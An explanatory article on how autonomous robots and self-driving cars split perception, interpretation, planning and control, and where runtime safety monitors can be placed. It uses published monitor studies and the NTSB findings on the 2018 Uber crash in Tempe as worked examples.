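# Separating perception, interpretation and action in autonomous systems, and where to place safety checks

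## How autonomous machines divide sensing, interpretation and action

Autonomous machines are robots and vehicles, such as self-driving cars, warehouse carts and camera-guided robot arms, that move without a person steering each movement. Most run their software as a chain of stages. Perception turns sensor data into reports of what is physically present and where. Interpretation works out what those things are, how they are moving and what they will probably do next. A planner then chooses the machine's path and speeds for the next few seconds, and a controller turns this plan into commands for the motors, steering or brakes.

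Engineers like this division because they can replace one stage without rebuilding the rest and trace a fault to the stage that caused it. They can also place a safety check, or monitor, between any two consecutive stages. This separate component tests the first stage's results while the machine is running and, if necessary, stops them from reaching the next. Whether it prevents an accident depends on what information it receives and how much time is left when it acts.

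### Shakey and the sense-plan-act cycle

The best-known early machine of this kind was Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports. Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors, and was linked by radio to a large computer. The computer kept a model of the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements, such as the robot's coordinates, whether a door was open and which room a box was in. A program called STRIPS planned a sequence of actions that would lead from the current state to a goal, and lower-level routines then made the robot roll, turn and push objects.

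A statement on the list, such as one that the robot was next to a box, became false once the robot had rolled away. The software therefore linked each such statement to the basic facts it depended on. When a program asked for the statement, the software deleted it if those facts no longer held.

Roboticists call the pattern sense-plan-act. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes its pure form, in which information flows only from sensors to world model to plan to motors, and identifies two problems with it. First, planning takes time, so the world may change before the plan is ready. Second, if one step of a plan has an unexpected result, the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they weren't meant for. Researchers called the second problem "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop button.

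Shakey's design was less naive than the pure form because its top software layer, PLANEX, monitored each plan as the robot carried it out and replanned from that point if something had gone wrong (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). Shakey's builders also simplified its surroundings by painting the blocks in uniform colours, choosing floor tiles without visible markings and lighting the rooms to remove most shadows. The robot moved slowly enough that an outdated plan did little damage.

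Shakey also had a recognisable safety check on commands. It would not move while a cat whisker was touching something, whatever the plan required, although a program could switch this reflex off. The whiskers bent only after contact had happened, but that was good enough for a slow robot among painted blocks.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks of MIT thought roboticists had divided the problem the wrong way, and his objection in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) was largely practical. A robot built as a chain of modules cannot run until every module exists, and a later change to one module must either keep its interfaces the same or be matched by changes to the neighbouring modules.

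Brooks instead divided the work by behaviour. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it wanders without hitting things, and at level 2 it heads for distant places. The levels continue up to 7, where the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Each layer has its own path from sensors to motors. The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly, never alters it again, and adds the next layer on top. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and replace some of its signals, which is why Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture.

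Allen was the first robot to use it. *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) describes Allen as a ring of twelve sonar sensors on a motorised base, with a cable to an off-board computer. Its lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with closer objects pushing harder. It added the forces, and if the total was large enough, the robot turned and rolled in the direction of the combined force. A separate reflex halted the robot if it was moving forward and something was straight ahead. This layer used only the echoes and did not identify the objects that produced them, so it did not distinguish a wall from a person.

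Allen ran for several hours without hitting anything. Brooks noted that the people walking around it had been careful to move slowly, and that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room could still have caused a collision. Two later robots, the converted toy cars Tom and Jerry, were so fast for the short range of their sensors that they needed an active braking scheme to stop in time, as Brooks recalled in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990).

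The layered design is attractive for safety because the bottom layer keeps working when the layers above it are late or broken. A robot whose planner has missed its deadline still has a halt reflex. But higher layers in subsumption generally suppress lower ones, and a safety check needs the reverse. Gat quotes an early critic, Hartley, who argued that the low level sometimes ought to override the high one. Allen's halt reflex avoided this problem only because the layer above did not suppress it.

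The design's lack of memory was another weakness. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should sense it often and store little about it. But sonar can glance off a smooth wall and return no echo, and a robot without memory may then drive into the wall. Gat points out that a robot that remembered the wall from a moment ago could conclude that it was still there.

### Three layers

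Around 1990, at least three research groups arrived at similar compromises more or less independently. Gat, who led one group to its design, credits a 1989 thesis by Firby with the earliest description. The resulting three-layer architecture divides software by how it relates to time. The bottom layer, a controller, runs fast loops from sensors to motors and keeps almost no memory. A sequencer uses a record of what has happened to choose which loop should run. A deliberator makes plans using predictions about the future. Planning is slow, and the controller may switch behaviour several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

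Two of Gat's rules for the controller also apply directly to safety checks. Each cycle must finish within a fixed, short time. Each routine should at least detect its own failures so that the sequencer or the deliberator can respond, since no routine on a real robot works every time.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Driving software kept the chain and repeats it many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order as perception, prediction of the next several seconds, planning and control. Some newer systems instead use an end-to-end model, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or a motor command. The chain is still the default in version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving system, according to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*. Autoware's documentation is detailed enough to trace how the chain handles one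 person.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car. The car's lidar, a laser scanner, measures a cloud of points, a few of which lie on the pedestrian. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes two ways to turn the points into objects.

In one processing path, a neural network searches the point cloud for objects such as pedestrians and vehicles. It covers 76.8 metres in each direction, divided into cells 0.32 metres wide, and gives each candidate object a score. The default network drops candidates that score below 0.35. It passes on the position, shape and class of each remaining object.

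The other route uses no neural network. Software removes the points that belong to the ground, then those that match a stored map of the fixed surroundings, and groups the rest into clusters. A filter then keeps only the clusters that lie on the lanes. The first route drops a pedestrian who scores 0.34, but the second may keep that person as an unlabelled cluster. If the pedestrian were still on the kerb, the lane filter might remove the cluster too, and both routes would miss them.

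Autoware groups object detection and classification under "perception", along with tracking and prediction. Perception and interpretation are still worth separating, even when one network detects and classifies an object in a single pass, because they can fail separately. A system can correctly detect an object in the lane but misidentify it.

The tracker then matches new detections with earlier ones, gives the pedestrian an identity number and estimates a velocity. By default it publishes results ten times a second. If one detector briefly misses the pedestrian, the tracker can continue the track, but it deletes old tracks. A prediction module then uses the lanes on the map to predict where the pedestrian may go. The planner receives only a limited set of likely paths, each with a probability, and no information about the many other things the pedestrian might do.

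By this stage the system represents the pedestrian as a short record. In Autoware's interface, the record holds the probability that the object exists, its class and the confidence in that class, its position and motion, its predicted paths and its shape. Some systems pass on less. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that a detector typically outputs only a bounding box and a class label, leaving out context that could have improved later decisions. Autoware's record also omits some context. For example, the camera may have captured the pedestrian looking down at a phone, but the record has no field for this.

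The planner combines these records with traffic signals, a map of blind spots and the obstacle points. If all has gone well, it produces a plan that stops the car short of the pedestrian. The plan contains positions and speeds but not the reason for stopping. The controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, which reflect the pedestrian's presence only in the amount of braking.

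Errors pass from one module to the next along with the data. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) argues that existing modular systems have not shown a practical way to stop errors from building up across detection, tracking and prediction while still running in real time. Separating the modules helps an engineer find a fault afterwards, but keeping that fault from affecting the brakes also requires a check that detects it early enough.

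### The point of no return

How early is a matter of physics. At some point on the way to the pedestrian, no action open to the car can still prevent the harm. Passing that point is an unsafe commitment. If braking is the only option, the point lies at the car's stopping distance:

d = vτ + v²/2b

Here v is the speed, τ (tau) is the reaction time and b is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The term vτ is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, and v²/2b is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and almost 29 metres while slowing, about 39 metres in all. A check that acts with less than this distance left cannot prevent the collision by braking.

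Late braking can still make the collision less severe. If the half-second of reaction time begins with the pedestrian 30 metres away, the car brakes over the last 20 metres and arrives at about 11 metres per second instead of 20. Swerving might avoid the pedestrian if the next lane is free, so a collision becomes unavoidable at the stopping distance only if the car has no room to swerve.

At 20 metres per second, cutting the reaction time to zero would shorten the 39-metre stopping distance by only 10 metres. The other 29 depend on the tyres and the road. Speed matters far more, because braking distance grows with its square. At 20 metres per second, if a pedestrian is already in the road when the car comes within the 76.8-metre range of Autoware's default detector, the system has about 1.9 seconds before it must begin to react. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the stopping distance is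 about 79 metres, so a car relying on this detector alone could not stop in time even if it began to react as soon as the pedestrian came within range. The toy-sized robots Tom and Jerry had the same problem.

### Four places for a check

Many designs pair a doer, a component that proposes actions, with a checker, a separate and simpler component that can veto them. A veto stops or replaces an action before the machine carries it out. The fallback is what the machine does after a veto, such as braking to a stop or handing control to a simpler controller. The names vary, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) found safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers in the literature for much the same thing.

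Safety checks can be placed at four points along the chain, including perception and interpretation. An optional Autoware component checks perception by deleting any detected object that has no obstacle points to support it. This protects against phantom objects but doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian. A check on interpretation tests classes, tracks and predictions, for instance by comparing an object's predicted path with its motion so far.

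A check on the plan tests the path and speeds before the car follows them. Autoware has designed a "safety gate" that removes unsuitable candidate paths before another step picks one of the rest, and a separate input lets backup planners supply alternatives. The gate's rules cover vehicle limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks. Version 2.0.0 does not launch the gate yet, but it does run a planning validator after the planner. The check on the command comes last, in the same position as Shakey's whisker reflex.

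Some designs put monitors around the whole chain. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor to test whether the vehicle is behaving correctly and another to flag scenes unlike those its developers tested. When either finds a problem, control can pass to a human safety operator, and it returns to the vehicle only after the operator confirms.

An earlier check has more time and more information about the scene, while a later check covers more faults. A check on perception can use most of those 1.9 seconds, enough to wait for another few scans before deciding. But it cannot catch a fault that arises later, such as a planner that receives an accurate report of the pedestrian and still steers into them. A check on the command covers that fault and every earlier one, since all of them end in the same missing brake command. However, it has little time and little information, because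 an instruction to hold 20 metres per second is identical whether the road is empty and the instruction is harmless, or someone is in the lane and it is lethal.

A late check therefore needs some evidence of its own about what is in front of the machine, as Allen's halt reflex had from its sonar. How separate that evidence has to be from the main system's is a hard question. One possible source is Autoware's obstacle points, which can still include a person whom the neural network has missed. *Perception component design* calls these points "more primitive than detected objects", but producing them still takes some interpretation. The same document lists things they should leave out, including grass, water splashes, newspapers and plastic bags. To leave out a newspaper, software first has to tell it from something the car must not hit.

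## Checking what the sensors and detectors report

A car on the road has no true list of the objects in front of it to compare with its detector's report. If the detector misses a pedestrian, its report looks the same as one for an empty lane, so the planner gets no warning. A check on perception must therefore rely on indirect evidence. Another sensor or an earlier frame (one complete scan or camera image) may contradict the report, the input may be unlike the detector's training data, or a second, simpler detector may find something in the raw data that the first one missed.

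Missed objects are the errors most worth catching. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that, of the errors it introduced into simulated cars' perception results, missed detections and blind regions raised the odds of an accident most. However, fault rates of 1% and 5% made no statistically significant difference. This may be because the next frame usually corrects a single miss, in which case the dangerous misses are the ones that persist.

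### Other sensors and earlier frames

Cameras and lidars tend to fail in different conditions, so comparing their outputs is an obvious check. The test vehicle in *Connected Dependability Cage* runs one neural network on camera images and another on lidar scans, and each produces a list of objects. Calibration puts both lists into the same coordinates, so a monitor can look for discrepancies, such as a pedestrian who appears on only one list.

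A discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is wrong. The camera network may have reported a person who isn't there, or the lidar network may have missed one who is. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) combines many such comparisons in a graph, which software uses to identify the faulty modules. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using software to predict the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then suspecting the sensor whose output differs more from the prediction.

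Comparing components can also miss a fault, because several faulty components can give the same wrong answer, as *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) points out. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a similar case from a real-world test at 25 mph (40 km/h). A person was partly blocking the view of a stop sign, and at first the detection models all missed the sign.

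Few measurements of pure cross-sensor checks have been published. The closest recent figures come from *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), which describes a tracker that combines radar and camera data. The tracker deletes a spurious radar object after a while if no matching object of the same class appears nearby. Mistakes in pairing radar objects with camera objects led to false-positive rates of about 4.2% and 4.5%. A deletion rule like this could also remove a real pedestrian whom the camera network kept missing. Radar has trouble tracking pedestrians, so the lack of a radar match is weak evidence that nobody is there.

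Comparison with earlier frames relies on object permanence, which *BeyondSight* (2026) defines as the requirement that the system keep an observed object in its records while the object is temporarily out of view. The software predicts where each recorded object should be now and compares that with the new detections. If a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a parked van 40 metres ahead, the van should be 38 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. If the detector no longer reports the van, something may be hiding it, or the detector may have missed it.

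This works only while the tracker keeps its record of the object. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, this would take 1.4 seconds. There is also nothing to compare if the detector has never detected the object.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that also uses earlier frames, but it reads the activity inside the detector's neural network instead of comparing lists of objects. The monitor reduces this activity to simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, and passes four frames' worth to a small second network that estimates whether the detector has just missed something. The test used 6,019 lidar frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In 918 of them,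 the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead, or had misplaced one by more than 3 metres.

The monitor's threshold can be stricter or looser, and catching more failures means more false alarms:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | Frames without a miss that it also flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

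At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and nearly 3,900 false ones. A matched monitor that read only the current frame did slightly worse, raising false alarms on 81.8% of good frames. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

### The detector's own confidence

Detectors already attach a confidence score to each object, so a simpler check would raise an alarm when the scores are low. Yatbaz and colleagues also tested this, using the highest score in each frame. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen frame with a miss as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. Their own monitor reached 0.704, while the confidence check reached 0.436, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

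This is probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more that the detector recognises easily. A frame with six clearly visible cars and one missed cyclist has a high top score.

A detector scores only the objects it proposes, so a check that relies on scores can't catch a pedestrian for whom the network proposes no candidate. If a pedestrian scores just below the detector's threshold, a check could still use that score. Neural networks can also give high scores to wrong answers, such as an incorrect object label.

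Low confidence is evidence of a fault only if it is more common when the detector is wrong than when it is right. At the threshold Yatbaz and colleagues chose, the confidence check flagged 98.4% of the frames in which the detector missed an object and 99.0% of the frames in which it did not. An alarm was therefore almost useless for identifying misses.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs as they arrive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, treats it as only one part of monitoring a machine. In one simple form of detection, engineers first run the training images through the network and store the resulting patterns of internal activity. For each new image, the monitor measures the distance between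 the image's pattern and the fifth-closest stored one, and raises an alarm if that distance is too great.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested this method and two related ones on 2,693 everyday photographs. Without monitoring, the detector found 64.3% of the people in them. Each method then rejected the images it rated as risky, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the remaining images, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people, a much smaller improvement than effective methods would have produced. The three methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing.

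The three novelty-based methods failed because the photographs showed familiar scenes. A person half hidden behind a van is hard to detect even in an ordinary street. Novelty was more useful when the images were different, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, where the best method averaged 0.689. Even so, this kind of monitor may not react to an unusual scene made of familiar objects.

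Zimmermann and colleagues got much better results by training a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. Its AUROC on the everyday photographs was 0.929, and the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. In bad weather the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The comparison with the other methods is uneven because they had no examples of failures to learn from. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and the researchers leave its speed for future work.

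### A second detector with provable limits

The monitors of Yatbaz and Zimmermann can warn that a frame contains a missed object, but they don't locate it, which a second detector can do. To limit the extra work, *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs a second detector only in the areas of an image where an unseen object would change the car's plan. In one example, the first detector missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person standing at its open boot. The second detector found the car, and the system slowed down instead of keeping its speed.

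Nobody can say in advance exactly which objects a neural network will miss. Simple geometric methods applied to lidar points, such as Autoware's clustering, are more predictable. The racing car in *HALO* (2025) also runs such a method alongside a neural detector and radar.

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) set out to prove which obstacles the Depth Clustering algorithm will always detect. They had looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion.

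They first cut the task down to reporting what a car needs to avoid a collision, which is the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't matter whether the obstacle is a van or a wall. Reporting an obstacle as closer than it is only makes the ride worse, so the strict limit applies to reporting it as farther away than it is.

A rotating lidar has its lasers stacked vertically, so each step of the rotation produces a column of points that starts on the road near the car. The algorithm measures the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points in the column. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright wall. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

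If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope changes from 0° on the road to some intermediate value between the last road point and the first obstacle point, then to 90° between the two obstacle points. These two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more. That is far above the threshold, so the algorithm cannot mistake the obstacle for road. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how steeply the line rises from the last road point to the obstacle point.

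Beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them. Bansal and colleagues calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line that never falls below it. The algorithm is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x when

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Three conditions apply:

- The beams must come back. Fog, dust, rain and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
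- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar they studied.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. This excludes the nearest 6.7 metres, which other, lower-mounted lidars can cover.

They tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as found. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and the remaining 10 came from successive frames in which the algorithm had split the same vehicle into two boxes, so by their count it missed no obstacles.

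This is a good result, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves and did not measure how often the algorithm reports an obstacle that isn't there. The count of 7,565 also includes the same objects in frame after frame, so the number of different objects is smaller.

### From detection distance to safe speed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this algorithm as the checker for a complete driving system, with Baidu's open-source Apollo 5.0 as the doer. The name refers to Simplex, an older design in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one.

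Whenever either list of objects changes, the checker goes through the obstacles the lidar algorithm found. If Apollo's list doesn't cover an obstacle, the checker uses the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration to work out everywhere it could be during the time the car needs to stop. If this region overlaps the car's path, the checker overrides Apollo and brakes.

Braking helps only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which the algorithm is certain to find the obstacle. The bound turns this into a speed limit:

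1. A safety rule sets the height y of the lowest obstacle that the car must avoid.
2. Rearranging the bound gives the greatest distance at which the algorithm is certain to find it, x = (y − b)/k. If the lidar's range is shorter than this, the range applies instead.
3. Subtracting a small safety margin leaves the distance d in which the car has to stop.
4. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the limit:

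v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

Here τ is again the reaction time. The braking rate is now a, because b already stands for part of the bound.

Bansal and colleagues' simulation used an obstacle height of 0.75 metres for the back of a saloon car, a margin of 0.1 metres, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.01 seconds. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. A car at that speed needs 21.1 metres to stop, so the guaranteed detection distance must have been about 21 metres, even though the lidar's range was 100 metres. The simulated lidar had only 32 beams, spread over a wide angle. For Waymo's 64-beam lidar, the minimum height stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres. With the same braking and reaction time, a 75-metre detection distance would allow about 33 m/s (120 km/h).

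The assumed reaction time is optimistically short. In the group's measurements, the lidar algorithm took up to 38 milliseconds and the comparison up to 10 more, not counting any wait for the next scan. Brakes also take time to build up force. With the half-second reaction time from the earlier pedestrian example, the limit drops from 17.7 to 14.4 metres per second (52 km/h).

Weather can lower the speed limit further. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres would reduce the original limit to about 12 metres per second. At a range of 1 metre, the simulated lidar's lowest beam, which meets the road 3.9 metres away, would not reach the ground, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

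### Perception Simplex in simulation

The main experiment placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path, 10 to 100 metres ahead. The car started at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. In the first set of runs, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which shows the best that braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's list and left the checker to respond. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

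Below 17.71 metres per second, runs with the deleted obstacle had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked immediately. This supports the calculation, although the experiment included only three speeds below the limit (5, 10 and 15 metres per second). Above the limit, the checker sometimes found the obstacle too late, and the car collided more often than with immediate braking. Even below the limit, a car that started at 15 metres per second only 10 metres from the vehicle did not have enough room to stop.

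A later simulation gives a better idea of the checker's drawbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a less cautious successor to Perception Simplex, paired the same kind of checker with a different driving network. When the network missed an obstacle in its own lane, it crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. When the missed obstacle was in the next lane, the network finished all ten runs safely on its own. It finished only one with Perception Simplex, because the checker had no information about where the lanes were and usually issued a false veto, braking the car to a halt.

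### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb into the car's path. The checker allows for movement when it estimates the risk of a collision, and it may well brake in time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Bansal and colleagues still described crossing traffic as an open problem in 2026.

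The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work. If the main system relies on the same lidar as the checker, a lidar fault could hide an obstacle from both. Even if the lidar works, the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and a filter could delete a real obstacle that the earlier step found.

The checker establishes that an obstacle exists but not what it is, so it cannot tell a harmless object from a dangerous one of the same size, or correct Apollo when Apollo misclassifies a cyclist as a parked car. Its only emergency response is to brake. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If Apollo misses the deer, the checker brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it, because the checker cannot determine whether swerving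 into other traffic would be worse.

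## Checking classification and prediction, and the 2018 Uber crash

A car can hit an object even when the detector reports its position correctly, because the planner also relies on a forecast of where the object will be over the next few seconds. That forecast depends partly on the object's class. A bicycle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it, while a pedestrian in the same spot is probably crossing. If the software assigns the wrong class, the forecast can be badly wrong.

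On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 SUV, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the SUV's recorded data, which show the output of each stage of the chain as the car approached her.

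### The last six seconds

The SUV was travelling in the right-hand of two lanes at about the 45 mph (72 km/h) speed limit. The woman came from the central reservation on its left, at a place without a crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had working street lights. The SUV carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault.

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave most objects a goal based on their class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along it. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict its path. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had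 no goal either, but the software could still predict a path from the person's speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history. After each change, it treated a walking person as a new object with one known position and no known speed.

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and crossing the turn lanes to the left of the SUV. The rest of the record reads as follows:

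| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
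| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The small drop in speed had nothing to do with her. The SUV was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

The lost history explains only the "stationary" forecasts. Whenever a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. Even the correct class might not have been enough, since the design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

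At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path to the right of what appeared to be a stationary object at the edge of the lane. The object was a woman walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the path no longer avoided her.

### Why the SUV did not brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over during that time. Uber called this action suppression. It had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the SUV swerve or brake violently. The operator received no alert when the second began.

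When the second ended, the SUV was designed to brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the SUV travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked only after the collision.

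The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved. They put the SUV about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, moving at 19.3 metres per second. A car that brakes at a steady rate b over a distance s slows from speed v to

u = √(v² − 2bs)

With braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed u is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, the estimate rises to about 27 mph. Both figures assume that the pedestrian would still have been in the SUV's path, but a slower SUV would have reached her later, and she might have walked clear.

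They also leave out Uber's limit on jerk. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the time remaining. Under that limit, the SUV would have hit her at an estimated 30 to 35 mph even if it had started braking immediately. Removing the one-second delay would have helped much less than it first appears to, unless Uber had also raised the jerk limit.

By the same arithmetic, with a 0.3-second delay and no jerk limit, the SUV had to begin reacting about 1.8 seconds before impact to stop short of her. At that moment the software was still forecasting a bicycle travelling along the next lane. At least for braking at 7 m/s², the SUV could no longer stop in time when the software first recognised an emergency, so a check that waited for the forecast to show a collision would have come too late.

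### The operator and Volvo's brakes

Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

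Her inattention was not an isolated event either. She had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads that evening. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each vehicle's crew from two people to one. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes people as "poor monitors of automation", and research in several industries supports this. Attention tends to fall as a system becomes more reliable, because the person watching it has less to do.

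The SUV also had a separate safety check that might have helped. Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and bicyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, for two reasons:

- Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals.
- Volvo had not designed the brake module to decide which command took priority if both systems asked for braking.

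After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the SUV avoided her in 17 of the variations because braking gave her enough time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

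The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is optimistic for a dark road, and Volvo was testing its own product. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the top speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the SUV was going slightly faster. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scene on a closed course at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. Crash records from ordinary traffic are better evidence of how often automatic braking works, but these tests make it quite plausible that it would have saved her.

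Uber fixed both technical obstacles before it resumed testing in December 2018. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, at which full braking takes about a third of a second to build up. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

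### Keeping an object's history

An earlier check has to examine the tracks and forecasts. The most obvious repair is to keep an object's history when its class changes. A few earlier positions would have shown that the woman was moving across the road, however the software classified her. Uber made this change too, and added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian.

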